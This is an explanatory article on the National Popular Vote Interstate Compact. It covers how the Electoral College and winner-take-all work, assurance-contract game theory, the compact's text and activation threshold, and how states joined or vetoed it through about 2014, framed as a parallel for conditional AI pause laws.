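# The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact: a law that waits for other states to join, and what it shows about conditional AI pause laws

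## How presidents are elected, and what a law that waits for others is

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement among American states to give the presidency to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have enacted it in identical terms, but as of December 2026 it is not in effect. It will bind its members only once they hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, the votes that formally choose a president. They hold 222, according to *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* (2026), a status page from National Popular Vote, the nonprofit that campaigns for the compact.

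Some people would like AI development to stop but don't want their own state or country to stop alone, because developers elsewhere could carry on. A conditional AI pause law would halt or limit the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems in a jurisdiction only once specified other jurisdictions adopt the same limit. The compact has the same design, and legislatures have been voting on it for nearly twenty years.

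### Electoral votes and winner-take-all

Americans elect their president indirectly. A voter who marks the ballot for a candidate is choosing a slate of electors, generally picked by the candidate's party, who then vote for president. The National Archives' official guide, *Electoral College*, explains that each state gets one elector for each of its members of the House of Representatives, a number that depends on population, plus two for its senators, regardless of population. The District of Columbia gets three. California currently has 54 electoral votes and Wyoming has 3. The electors meet in their own states in December, and Congress counts their votes on January 6. A candidate needs a majority, 270, to win. If nobody reaches it, the House chooses the president.

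The Constitution leaves each state to appoint its electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct". Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia use a winner-take-all rule, which gives all of their electoral votes to the candidate with the most popular votes there, even without a majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative*. Maine and Nebraska instead give two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner in each congressional district. In 2016, Maine's four votes split three to one, the first split since the state adopted this system, according to the National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results*.

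Winner-take-all is therefore a matter of state law, and a legislature can replace it without an amendment to the Constitution. The compact depends on that power, though its opponents dispute whether states may use it together in this way.

### Losing the national vote and winning

Under winner-take-all, the size of a candidate's lead in a state does not affect the result. Imagine three states with 100 voters and 10 electoral votes each. Candidate A wins two of them by 51 to 49 and loses the third by 20 to 80. Candidate B has 178 votes to A's 122, but A wins the election by 20 electoral votes to 10.

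Before 2000, a candidate had last won the presidency while losing the popular vote in 1888. In the 2000 election, the Democrat Al Gore received 50,999,897 votes and the Republican George W. Bush 50,456,002, according to Federal Election Commission figures that the A-Mark Foundation cites. Gore led by 543,895 votes, or about half a percentage point. Bush won the electoral vote 271 to 266, according to the National Archives' *2000 Electoral College Results*, and one elector from the District of Columbia left the ballot blank. Florida's 25 electoral votes decided the election. Bush won them by 537 votes, after a dispute that went to the Supreme Court.

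The two electors that every state gets for its senators also mattered that year. Bush carried 30 states, while Gore carried 20 and the District of Columbia. If each state and the District had had two fewer electors, Bush would have had 211 electoral votes and Gore 225, counting the blank ballot as a Gore vote.

The gap in 2016 was much larger. Hillary Clinton, the Democrat, led Donald Trump by just under 2.87 million votes, 48.18% to 46.09%, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017). Trump won by 304 electoral votes to 227, with seven electors voting for other people. He led by 10,704 votes in Michigan, 22,748 in Wisconsin and 44,292 in Pennsylvania, and these 77,744 votes brought him 46 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Clinton led by almost 4.27 million votes in California, but a lead of one vote would have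 brought her the same 55 electoral votes. This time the senators' electors did not change the outcome, since Trump would still have been well ahead without them.

### Swing states

A swing state is one that either party could win, and presidential candidates campaign almost entirely in these states. Otis (2024), in *Presidential campaign events in 2024*, counted 261 in-person events by the candidates for president and vice president between the party conventions and Election Day. Seven states hosted 94% of them: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Thirty-two states had none. Montanaro (2024) reported for the broadcaster NPR that almost two-thirds of all spending in the race went to the same seven states, including more than $600 million to Pennsylvania.

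National Popular Vote's *Almost All (94%) of 2024 Presidential Campaign was Concentrated on 7 States* counts 225 electoral votes as safe for the Democrat and 218 as safe for the Republican. The other 95, from seven states and one district each in Maine and Nebraska, decided the election. Another hundred thousand votes for either side in California or Texas would not have changed the outcome. The seven states have a little under 20% of the country's population. The list of contested states changes over time. Nearly all the campaign events were held in 14 states in 2008 and in 12 from 2012 to 2020.

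FairVote, which compiled the event counts, and National Popular Vote have both long supported the compact. But a count of public rallies leaves little room for bias, and the spending figures show the same pattern.

### Interstate compacts and trifectas

An interstate compact is a legally binding contract between states. Typically each legislature enacts the same text as a statute, and no member can then change the terms alone. The Colorado River Compact, for example, divides the river's water among seven western states. About 200 compacts were in force in 2019, and Virginia belongs to 40, more than any other state. The Compact Clause of the Constitution requires Congress to consent to agreements between states, but the Supreme Court has read that requirement narrowly, so many compacts operate without express consent. Legal opinion is divided on whether the National Popular Vote compact could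 do the same.

A state normally joins the compact by passing an ordinary law. The bill must pass both chambers of the legislature, and the governor can veto it. Americans call it a trifecta when one party holds the governorship and both chambers. A trifecta removes the most obvious obstacle to a bill, though the bill can still fail because members of the same party disagree. In November 2026 Democrats gained trifectas in Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all swing states that have not joined, so the compact could now plausibly take effect before the 2028 election.

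### Assurance contracts

Before anyone drafted the compact, economists already called this kind of arrangement an assurance contract, a pledge that binds each signer only if enough others also sign. *Assurance Contracts* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses the example of a lighthouse, which is useless unless complete. People willing to pay a share hold back because they fear the rest of the money will never arrive. If each promises to pay only when the promises cover the full cost, nobody risks paying for an unfinished lighthouse. The fundraising site Fundable worked this way, holding contributions in escrow and returning them if a project missed its goal.

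A small numerical example shows what such a contract changes. Five towns share a lake, and each pours waste into it. If at least four of them stop, the lake recovers and every town gains 5, including one that has not stopped. A town loses 2 by stopping, so it ends up 2 worse off if it stops alone and 3 better off if four stop together. Now suppose the towns can sign a contract that requires signers to stop only if at least four towns sign. The table shows a town's result, depending on what it does and how many of the other four stop or sign.

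| What the town does | Two or fewer others join | Three others join | All four others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops without a contract | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Signs the contract | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The contract turns the −2 into a 0, so signing early is now safe. When exactly three others have signed, the town's own signature decides whether the lake recovers, and the town gains 3 by signing. But in the last column, where the other four have all signed, the fifth town does better by staying out, because it gets the clean lake and saves the cost.

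Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates these two difficulties with the story of a town that must build a dike before a flood. A resident who works while the others stay at home loses 100 in wasted effort. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. The mayor then announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. This removes the fear of wasted effort, because a resident who turns up when too few others do now loses nothing. Residents are still tempted to free ride, because they gain 950 by staying at home while the others build and only 900 by helping.

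The mayor could go further and go ahead with the dike only if every resident takes part. Staying at home would then mean no dike, so there would be no reward for free riding. But a single refusal or mistake would flood the town. Anyone who sets a threshold for an assurance contract faces this tradeoff, because a threshold below unanimity can survive some refusals but leaves a reward for refusing.

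Even when everyone would gain from the contract, it can fail because people expect it to. In Tabarrok's analysis, the outcomes in which everyone signs and in which nobody signs are both stable. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, residents who expect the contract to fail stay at home, and so it fails. For a state legislature, the equivalent burden is committee time and a recorded vote that opponents can use at the next election.

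Tabarrok's remedy is a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the threshold is missed. In the lake example, a bonus of 1 means that a town that signs a failing contract ends up with 1 instead of 0. Signing is then better than staying out unless all four other towns have signed. If the threshold is five, that exception disappears because the contract fails unless every town signs, so signing is the better choice whatever a town expects its neighbours to do. The compact has no such bonus, so a state that joins gets nothing from it unless enough others join too.

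### Conditional statutes

A conditional statute is an assurance contract written into law. The legislature enacts it, but its duties begin only when a stated outside event occurs, in this case when enough other states enact the same law. The activation threshold is how much membership is needed to trigger those duties. The compact sets this threshold in electoral votes rather than states, so California's membership counts 18 times as much as Vermont's.

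States wait for the same reason as in the lake example. A state that acted alone in giving its electors to the national popular vote winner would sometimes override its own voters, and it would get little in return, since the other states could still elect the candidate who lost the popular vote. Once states with 270 electoral votes have made the same commitment, the popular vote winner has an electoral majority whatever the remaining states do.

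The comparison with a private contract is imperfect, though. Fundable could hold a contributor's money until the campaign closed, but nobody can bind a legislature to its vote in the same way. Years may pass between the first state's enactment and the last, and a new majority can repeal the law in the meantime.

The states also differ from the five towns in what they stand to gain. Each town wants a clean lake and holds back only because it fears acting alone. A swing state may prefer the present system, which brings it campaign visits and spending. If Pennsylvania's legislators value that attention more than any benefit of a national vote, the promise that other states will join gives them no reason to sign.

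## 2001 to 2006: the idea and the text of the compact

### From a pledge to a conditional pledge

The idea that states could elect the president by popular vote without amending the Constitution goes back at least to the 1970s. *Direct Election of the President Without a Constitutional Amendment* (Read, 1976) proposed that each state unconditionally require its electors to vote for the candidate with the most votes nationwide. Read argued that states with as little as 20% of the electoral votes, about 108, would be enough in practice, because the loser of the popular vote would then need 270 of the other 430, or 63%, to win.

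That reasoning works only if the states making the pledge are politically mixed. The compact's current members hold twice as many electoral votes as Read's lower figure, but all of them have backed the Democrat in every recent presidential election, according to Vox's *A decades-long plan to abolish the Electoral College may finally pay off* (2026). An unconditional pledge by these states before 2016 would have moved one electoral vote, in Maine, from Trump to Clinton, and Trump would still have won.

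Robert Bennett, a law professor at Northwestern University, took up the idea in the spring of 2001 in the law journal *The Green Bag*. The reference site InfluenceWatch quotes Bennett's suggestion that a few states, "conceivably just one or two", could bring about direct election in practice. In the 2000 election, Gore received 266 electoral votes, so a law of this kind in any Bush state with at least four electoral votes would have made Gore president. But that state would have overruled its own voters, with no promise that any other state would do the same.

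The brothers Akhil and Vikram Amar, both law professors, addressed this difficulty in December 2001 in *How to Achieve Direct National Election of the President* (Amar and Amar, 2001). They began with an unconditional law like Read's and noted that the eleven largest states then had 271 electoral votes. If all eleven passed such a law, the national popular vote would decide the election even if the other 39 states stayed out. A constitutional amendment, by contrast, fails if any thirteen states refuse to ratify it.

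Amar and Amar then asked why New Jersey, which had 15 electoral votes at the time, would go first. Under winner-take-all, a candidate who wins New Jersey gains all 15. If the state split its votes in proportion to the popular vote, a landslide might give a candidate a 9 to 6 split instead of 6 to 9, so only three votes would be at stake, as in Wyoming. Pledging all 15 to the national winner would be worse. A candidate could lose New Jersey badly and still collect its electors, and those 15 might not be enough to elect the national winner. Amar and Amar called this "unilateral disarmament". They proposed a law under which the state backs the national winner if and only if states with at least 270 electoral votes between them have passed such laws. Until then, New Jersey would keep winner-take-all.

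In the same article, Amar and Amar also sketched a more ambitious version, a uniform "National Presidential Vote" that a commission of respected political scientists and journalists might run. It was meant to address questions left open by adding up the results of 50 separate state elections, such as who orders a recount in a close national race and what happens if one state lets 17-year-olds vote to enlarge its total. The compact's drafters chose the simpler course of adding up the states' own figures. Akhil Amar told Vox that he now has grave doubts about the compact, partly because no national body would oversee the count and partly because nearly all its support comes from one party. Vikram Amar continued to advocate the plan, according to Illinois Law, the law school where he was dean.

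### Why no state gives up winner-take-all alone

New Jersey's problem is a general one. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) models an election between two candidates in which each state has a fixed number of electoral votes, *w*. A state's popular margin, θ, ranges from −1 to 1, so a 60–40 result for the first candidate is 0.2 and a 40–60 result is −0.2. Before the election result is known, each state chooses any rule for dividing its electoral votes based on its margin. Under winner-take-all, the candidate who leads in the state gets all *w* votes. Under the proportional rule, the first candidate's lead in electoral votes is *w* × θ, so a state with 50 votes and a margin of 0.2 divides them 30 to 20.

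Each voter gains 1 if their preferred candidate wins and loses 1 otherwise. A state's average is therefore θ if the first candidate wins and −θ if the second does. Each state prefers the rule with the highest expected average, which also gives a randomly chosen voter there the best chance that their preferred candidate wins.

A state does best to use winner-take-all, whatever the other states do. If its voters prefer candidate A, by any margin, each additional electoral vote for A can turn a defeat into a victory in some close elections and can never turn a victory into a defeat, so the state should give A all its votes.

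When every state follows this reasoning, the size of each state's margin stops mattering, and two narrow wins outweigh a landslide in a third state of the same size. Any state could be on either side of such a result, so each would gain from a bargain that gave it less influence when its voters were almost evenly divided and more when they were nearly unanimous. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that, if no state has half of all the votes, some other set of rules would make every state better off than universal winner-take-all. But a state that adopted its part of that bargain alone would only lose influence. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

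Their numerical example has three states: Florida and New York with 29 electoral votes each, and Wyoming with 3. In each state, every margin is equally likely and independent of the margins in the other states. The table shows their results converted into the chance that a voter's preferred candidate wins.

| Rule in all three states | Florida | New York | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
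| Equal weight for each state, divided in proportion to its popular vote | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Actual electoral votes, divided in proportion to the popular vote | 66.6% | 66.6% | 51.7% |

Under winner-take-all, any two of these states outvote the third, so Wyoming's 3 votes are as powerful as Florida's 29. The second row is better for all three states. The third row helps the two large states at Wyoming's expense, and a direct popular vote would leave a Wyoming voter with barely more than a 50% chance. So the theorem shows that every state could gain from some agreement, but it need not be a national popular vote.

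If each state's margin comes independently from the same distribution and neither candidate has an advantage, then with enough states, every state does better when all of them divide their votes proportionally than when all use winner-take-all. Kikuchi and Koriyama's simulations with the actual electoral votes of the 50 states and the District of Columbia produce the same result. These assumptions ignore the difference between reliably Republican Wyoming and competitive Pennsylvania. The model also leaves out campaign visits and spending, which a swing state would expect to lose. It is therefore better at explaining why states don't abandon winner-take-all one at a time than at predicting which states would agree to abandon it together.

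The historical record fits the explanation. Most states have used winner-take-all since the 1830s, and a 2004 Colorado ballot measure to divide the state's electors proportionally won only 34.1% of the vote.

### What a partial compact would do

Kikuchi and Koriyama conclude that states need some way to act together. They also report findings by De Mouzon and colleagues (2019) on compacts that only some states join, which depend on whose votes the members count. In a regional compact, the members give all their electors to the candidate who wins the popular vote within the member states. As more states join, the members' welfare, again in the sense of voters getting the president they prefer, rises at first and later declines, while outsiders lose with each new member. The outsiders' losses outweigh the members' gains unless about 64% of the states join (exactly 2/π), so a small or medium-sized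 regional compact does harm overall.

In a national compact, the members back the winner of the national vote. Total welfare rises as more states join, and even outsiders mostly benefit. Total welfare is highest once a majority has joined, because the national vote then decides every election. The National Popular Vote compact is of this second kind. Amar and Amar also had a legal reason to prefer this kind. They thought a bloc that counted only its own members' votes would be more likely to need Congress's consent.

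On this measure, a national compact would do some good even without a majority of electoral votes. But the whole country would share the gains, while a member that gave up winner-take-all early would itself lose influence. The compact's condition protects members from that loss by letting them keep winner-take-all until together they hold a majority.

Once the compact reaches its threshold, a state outside it keeps winner-take-all, but its electoral votes can no longer change who wins. Its residents' ballots count towards the national total whether or not it joins. Staying out therefore gives the state no extra influence, whereas the fifth town in the lake example gained by staying out. The state's officials do, however, avoid ever having to appoint electors for a candidate their own voters rejected.

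### Lottery compacts and the 2006 draft

John Koza, a computer scientist and businessman, published a board game about Electoral College strategy in 1966. According to the Federalist Society's profile *John Koza*, he later co-founded Scientific Games, where he co-invented the scratch-off lottery ticket, and in the 1980s he and the lawyer Barry Fadem campaigned for states to set up lotteries. States used interstate compacts to run lotteries together, and Koza saw that a compact could also work for presidential elections.

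The 2004 election prompted Koza to act. Bush won both the presidency and the national popular vote, which he led by 3,012,171 votes. But if 59,393 of his voters in Ohio had switched to the Democrat, John Kerry, Kerry would have won by 272 electoral votes to 266, by National Popular Vote's count. Koza told Vox he was angry that Ohio had settled the election while the candidates ignored most of the country, including his own state, California.

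Koza founded National Popular Vote in 2006 to campaign for the plan. *Every Vote Equal*, the book on the plan by Koza, Fadem and colleagues (2024), dates its first edition to February 6 of that year. FairVote, which had helped develop the idea, endorsed the compact, as did the reform group Common Cause and the *Los Angeles Times*. National Popular Vote (2007) listed former members of Congress from both parties among its advisers in a memo. By September 2006 the California legislature had passed the bill, and Amar (2006), in *The Bill To Move the Country Toward Direct Presidential Elections*, urged Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger to sign it. No state joined until 2007.

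The 2006 draft was a compact, whereas the Amars had proposed that each state pass its own law and remain free to return to its old system for any future election. That freedom was one reason they thought their plan probably didn't need Congress's consent. A compact is also a contract, so while it is active its terms override any conflicting law of a member state, and a state can leave only as the contract allows. This gives each member more assurance about the others, but it also exposes the compact to the argument that the Compact Clause requires Congress to approve it.

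### What the text requires

The compact is 888 words long. The New York State Senate's *Adoption and text of compact* contains New York's version, which is part of the state's election law. Under the compact's first article, any state or the District of Columbia can join by enacting the agreement. Existing members have no say in who joins.

Each member state must hold a statewide popular election for president. The compact needs this requirement because the federal Constitution doesn't give citizens a right to vote for president, and legislatures have taken that vote away before. Shortly before the 1800 election, the Federalist legislatures of Massachusetts and New Hampshire feared that Thomas Jefferson would win their states' popular votes, so they repealed those elections and chose the electors themselves. The drafters' book, *Every Vote Equal*, recounts this in its chapter *The National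 Popular Vote Compact*.

After the election, the chief election official of each member state adds up the votes for each ticket in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, including those that have not joined. The ticket with the largest total is the national winner, even without a majority, and there is no runoff.

The compact's count includes only states that hold a statewide election in which people vote for presidential tickets. A state outside the compact could therefore remove its own votes from the total by cancelling its popular election, but it could not stop the members from completing the count. A state's ballot design could also keep its votes out of the count. In 1960, Alabama's voters chose electors individually, so no single figure showed how many people had voted for each ticket.

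Every member state must settle its count at least six days before the electors meet and send it to the other members within 24 hours. Members must accept as conclusive any official count that a state completes by the federal deadline. If the members all use the same figures, they should all name the same winner.

Each member then appoints the electors whom the winner's party nominated in that state. In 2004, for instance, about 55% of California's voters chose Kerry. Had the compact been in force, California would have appointed 55 Republican electors, who would have voted for Bush because he won the national popular vote.

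If the national vote is an exact tie, each member state appoints the electors of the candidate who won in that state, as it would under winner-take-all. If the national winner has too few or too many elector nominees in a member state, the winner can name that state's electors directly. Such details can matter. The Constitution bars federal officeholders from serving as electors, and in 1876 an Oregon elector was challenged because he had been a postmaster on Election Day. A commission rejected the challenge, and Rutherford Hayes became president by 185 electoral votes to 184.

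### When the compact takes effect

The text defines the activation threshold as a majority of all electoral votes, not as a fixed 270. A state counts towards the threshold only when its own law adopting the compact is in force. If a legislature passes the bill in June but the law takes effect in September, the state's electoral votes do not count until September. New York added a condition that its law would take effect only after two or more states had adopted the compact.

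The states must also have enacted the agreement "in substantially the same form". *Every Vote Equal* gives punctuation, numbering and typing errors as examples of the differences this phrase allows. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States* (2010) differs more, because it lacks the severability clause, which keeps the rest of the compact in force if a court strikes down one part. An opponent could argue that Massachusetts has not enacted the same agreement, and losing its 11 electoral votes would matter if the members' total were only just above 270. The argument looks weak, since the provisions on counting votes, appointing electors and withdrawing are the same in substance.

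The compact governs a presidential election only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on July 20 of that year, six months before the presidential term ends. If they first reached 270 electoral votes in August 2028, the compact would take effect, but every state would still choose its electors under its old rules that November.

July 20 is also the start of the withdrawal freeze. A member may leave at any other time by repealing its law, but a withdrawal during the last six months of a presidential term has no effect until a new president or vice president has qualified for office. Without this rule, a legislature could see from the polls, or even from the results, that its preferred candidate was about to lose the national vote, and leave in time to appoint different electors. Whether anyone could enforce the freeze against an unwilling state is disputed. The next election would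 follow this timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2028 | Members must hold a majority of electoral votes; withdrawal freeze begins |
| November 7, 2028 | Election Day |
| December 13, 2028 | Deadline for members' final counts |
| December 19, 2028 | Electors vote |
| January 6, 2029 | Congress counts the electoral votes |
| January 20, 2029 | New term begins; freeze normally ends |

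The governor of each member state, or the mayor of the District of Columbia, must notify all the other states when their own jurisdiction joins or withdraws and when the compact takes effect. The text names no central official to declare that the members have reached the threshold. Since electoral votes are public and easy to add up, a disagreement would more likely be about whether a particular state had validly enacted the compact.

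The compact ends if the country abolishes the Electoral College. Where the severability clause applies, a court could strike down one provision, such as the withdrawal freeze, and leave the rest in force.

### Why 270 is enough and 269 is not

Once the compact governs an election, the winner of the national popular vote receives all the members' electoral votes. At worst, the opponent wins every electoral vote outside the compact. The table shows the result if the compact operated with different numbers of electoral votes.

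| Members' votes | Votes outside | Worst result for the national winner |
|---|---|---|
| 222 | 316 | Loses, 222 to 316 |
| 269 | 269 | Ties, 269 to 269 |
| 270 | 268 | Wins, 270 to 268 |

A tie at 269 would send the election to the House of Representatives, where each state has one vote regardless of its population. The House need not choose the candidate with the most popular votes. In 1824 four candidates divided the electoral votes and nobody had a majority. Andrew Jackson led in both the electoral and the popular vote, but the House elected John Quincy Adams, with 13 states to Jackson's 7 (Neubauer, Schilling and Zeitlin, *Exploring Unpopular Presidential Elections*, 2012). With 270 electoral votes, the national winner has a majority, so the House does not choose the president.

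The threshold also ensures that the compact includes states whose electors it would redirect. Suppose that, under the old rules, a candidate would lose the popular vote but win the presidency. That candidate must have at least 270 electoral votes, which leaves at most 268 for everyone else. A group of states with 270 votes must therefore include some votes that would have gone to the loser of the popular vote. So whenever the compact changes who becomes president, at least one member has to appoint electors for a candidate who would not otherwise have received all of its votes. An unconditional pledge by today's members would have lacked this guarantee in 2016.

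The guarantee depends on electors voting as they promised. If the compact's members held exactly 270 electoral votes and the opponent won all the others, one elector breaking that promise would deny the national winner a majority. Seven electors voted for someone else in 2016. The risk is small in practice, because a candidate who wins the national vote will almost certainly also carry some states outside the compact.

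### If the members fall below a majority

A compact that has taken effect can later lose its majority, most clearly if a member withdraws. If Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all joined, the members would hold 283 electoral votes, 13 more than they need. Pennsylvania, with 19 votes, or Michigan, with 15, could then bring the total below 270 by withdrawing on its own, but Nevada, with 6, could not.

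The census can have the same effect without any legislature changing its mind. Every ten years the country redistributes House seats among the states by population, and electoral votes move with them, as they already have since the first states joined. If the members held 272 votes and lost three seats to faster-growing states outside the compact, they would have 269. The number of votes needed for a majority can also change. If Congress added two seats to the House and both went to outside states, there would be 540 electoral votes and a majority would be 271, so members with exactly 270 would be one short. Admitting a new state or amending the Constitution could also raise the total.

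In each case the compact would stay in force as a contract but would not govern the next presidential election. The drafters say it would "hibernate". The members would go back to choosing electors under their other laws, which are winner-take-all in nearly every member state. If enough states joined to restore the majority by July 20 of a later election year, the compact would govern that election, and the existing members would not have to enact it again.

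Together, the July 20 test and the withdrawal freeze keep a state from leaving the compact during an election. Suppose the members hold 272 votes on July 20, 2028, and a state with 10 votes repeals its membership in September. The withdrawal would not take effect until the new president or vice president had qualified, so the state would still have to appoint the national winner's electors that December. If the repeal instead took effect on July 19, the members would have 262 votes the next day, and the whole country would vote under the old rules. One legislature could therefore stop the compact from governing an election, but only if its repeal took effect more than three months before Election Day.

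The drafters expect such cases to be rare. Most of these changes take years or at least a full legislative process, so candidates would normally know well before July which rules applied. *Every Vote Equal* also predicts that more states would join once the compact was active, lifting the total safely above 270. The drafters cite the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote, as a precedent. It became law in 1920 once 36 of the 48 states had ratified it, and more states ratified it in the following years.

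The comparison is not very reassuring. The amendment bound those states whether or not they ratified it, and no state could have escaped it by reversing its decision, but members of the compact can leave. A state outside an active compact also has little practical reason to join, because its citizens' votes are counted anyway. A compact that took effect with 271 or 275 electoral votes might therefore stay close to the threshold for years, and its members would have to check before each presidential election whether they still had a majority.

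## 2007 to 2014: the first eleven members

On April 10, 2007, Maryland became the compact's first member, 411 days after the campaign's opening press conference, according to National Popular Vote's *Maryland*. Nine more states and the District of Columbia joined over the next seven years. The table gives each member's electoral votes at the time it joined.

| Member | Date | Electoral votes | Running total |
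|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | April 10, 2007 | 10 | 10 |
| New Jersey | January 13, 2008 | 15 | 25 |
| Illinois | April 7, 2008 | 21 | 46 |
| Hawaii | May 1, 2008 | 4 | 50 |
| Washington | April 28, 2009 | 11 | 61 |
| Massachusetts | August 4, 2010 | 12 | 73 |
| District of Columbia | October 12, 2010 | 3 | 76 |
| Vermont | April 22, 2011 | 3 | 77 |
| California | August 8, 2011 | 55 | 132 |
| Rhode Island | July 12, 2013 | 4 | 136 |
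| New York | April 15, 2014 | 29 | 165 |

Vermont has three electoral votes but raised the compact's total by only one, because the 2010 census had just reduced the existing members' total from 76 to 74. New Jersey, Illinois and Massachusetts had each lost one vote, and Washington had gained one. By 2014 the members had 165 votes, or 61% of the 270 needed. California and New York supplied 84 of the 165.

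### Maryland goes first

When Maryland's legislators debated the bill, no other state had joined, and nobody expected the compact to govern the 2008 election. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Anthony O'Donnell, who led the Republicans in the House of Delegates, asked "What's the hurry?" and proposed a commission to study the idea. The House rejected his proposal 76 to 58. Christopher Shank, another Republican, argued that the legislature had until 2012 to pass the law, since it could hardly matter before then.

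Kumar Barve, the Democratic majority leader, thought the delay was a reason to go ahead. He said Maryland would be "free to change our minds", and that going first would start a serious national discussion. The condition made voting yes less risky, but it also gave doubters a respectable reason to wait. The bill passed the House 85–54 and the Senate 29–17.

Its sponsor in the Senate, Jamie Raskin, was more interested in what would happen once the compact was active. Presidential candidates usually skipped Maryland, and Raskin told the Associated Press that a national vote would "reawaken politics in every part of the country", as quoted in JURIST's *Maryland governor signs law changing electoral college vote allocation* (2007).

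### How the campaign worked

In 2007 legislators introduced the National Popular Vote bill in 42 states. Some states quickly rejected it, including Montana, where the Senate voted 30–20 against it, and North Dakota, where the House voted 60–31 against it. But by September 2008 the bill had passed 21 legislative chambers, about a fifth of the country's total, according to FairVote's *E-Newsletter September 18, 2008* (2008). FairVote also used the newsletter to ask readers to write to the governor of California, who had not yet signed or vetoed the bill.

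The organisation hired lobbyists in almost every state that seriously considered joining. In *Popular-vote bill 'up in the air'*, DePledge (2007) attributed the bill's progress in Hawaii to Koza and one of the state's top lobbyists. An editorial in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2007) quoted an e-mail in which the lobbyist, John Radcliffe, told Koza that the plan was to "pass this thing without an education campaign", because most people would not understand it. The newspaper opposed the bill and presumably picked the most embarrassing line it could find, but the approach made sense for a subject that few voters follow.

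The campaign commissioned state polls to show legislators that it had public support. A December 2008 survey of 800 New York voters found 79% support for a national popular vote, and 66% among Republicans, according to National Popular Vote's *New York*. In Oklahoma, one of the most Republican states, National Popular Vote reported 81% support in 2009 and 79% in 2015.

These numbers probably overstate support for the compact itself. The 2015 pollsters asked whether the president should be the candidate with the most votes in all 50 states or whether the country should keep the current system, not whether Oklahoma should appoint electors for a candidate its voters had rejected. In a 2019 survey that the Congressional Research Service cites, Gallup asked separately about a constitutional amendment for direct election, which 55% favoured, and the compact, which 45% favoured and 53% opposed.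 England (2015), in *National Popular Vote stopped in Oklahoma House*, accepted that the campaign's polls were genuine but doubted that they meant much, since most people have never thought about the question and might easily change their minds.

Supporters also paid for legislators to attend seminars. KGOU's *All Expense Paid Trips For Legislators Legal To Accept* (2014) reported that several Oklahoma legislators had accepted expenses-paid trips to Miami and Las Vegas at FairVote's invitation, with another planned for St. Croix in the Virgin Islands. Because a nonprofit paid, the legislators did not have to disclose the trips. All three who spoke to the Associated Press said the seminars had not influenced their position. A group of Michigan lawmakers later attended a similar seminar in Hawaii, which its nonprofit sponsor described as education rather than lobbying, according to Bridge Michigan's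 *Michigan Republicans push popular vote bills*.

Above all, the campaign kept reintroducing bills that had failed. Seven of the eleven members joined only after an earlier bill had passed at least one chamber and then failed. In Massachusetts, both chambers approved the bill in 2008, but the session ended before the Senate took the final vote that state procedure requires. The legislature had to start again and passed the bill in 2010. Washington's Senate passed a bill in 2008 that died in the House, and both chambers passed a new one the next year. The campaign lost some time and money when a bill failed, but there was no lasting damage, because the states that had already joined remained members and the next legislature could take up the same text.

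### The vetoes in California and Hawaii

Governors were a harder obstacle. Arnold Schwarzenegger of California vetoed the bill in 2006 and 2008, and Linda Lingle of Hawaii vetoed it in 2007 and 2008. Both were Republicans facing Democratic legislatures, and they shared the same main objection.

In his 2006 veto message, reproduced in *Statement by FairVote Executive Director Rob Riche on Gov. Schwarzenegger's Veto* (Riche, 2006), Schwarzenegger acknowledged that the bill respected the national majority but objected that it "disregards the will of a majority of Californians". He liked the aim of making California matter in presidential campaigns, but would not give the state's electors to a candidate most Californians had voted against to achieve it.

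Lingle (2008) wrote in *Statement of Objections to Senate Bill No. 2898* that if the compact had been in force since Hawaii became a state, Hawaii's electors would four times have gone to a candidate its voters rejected: Richard Nixon in 1968, Ronald Reagan in 1980, George H. W. Bush in 1988 and George W. Bush in 2004.

These examples are weaker than they look, because all four Republicans won the presidency anyway and Hawaii's electors would only have added to their majorities. Judged by who became president, Hawaii's majority would never have done worse under the compact, and it would have done better in 2000, when Hawaii voted for Gore and the compact would have made him president.

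But the compact could have hurt Democrats. If Kerry had won Ohio in 2004, he would have won the presidency while losing the popular vote. Under the compact, Hawaii's four votes would have helped elect Bush instead, as the Honolulu Star-Bulletin pointed out. The governor of a Democratic state had reason to worry about such a split, which had nearly happened less than three years before.

Supporters answered in two ways. Santucci (2007), in *Disingenuous NPV veto messages hurt everyone*, accused the governors of ignoring the 270-vote condition. That condition keeps Hawaii from giving away its electors for nothing, but it doesn't answer Lingle's objection, which was to what the compact would do when it worked as intended. Riche had a better answer, citing polls showing that most Californians wanted the whole country to choose the president, with every vote counting equally. A voter can want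 Kerry to win and also want the candidate with the most votes to take office, even when that candidate is Bush. Californians might have felt differently the morning after such an election.

Some Democrats had doubts too. Angus McKelvey, a representative in Hawaii, said that the measure would still favour the larger states and that "we're not going to be any more empowered", according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Popular-vote bill goes to Lingle* (2008).

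Hawaii is the only member that joined over a governor's veto. In 2007 the Senate voted 20–5 to override Governor Lingle, but the House let the session end without voting. In 2008 both chambers voted to override, 20–4 in the Senate and 36–3 in the House, and Hawaii joined. The veto was one of four that legislators overrode that night, out of 13 that Lingle had issued (Borreca, 2008, *Legislature overrides 4 Lingle vetoes*).

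### What changed in California

Supporters in California never had the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The 2008 bill passed with 45 and 21. No Republican senator voted for it and one Democrat voted against it, according to Ballot Access News. Three senators who had backed the bill a year earlier did not vote, but their support would still have left it three votes short in the Senate.

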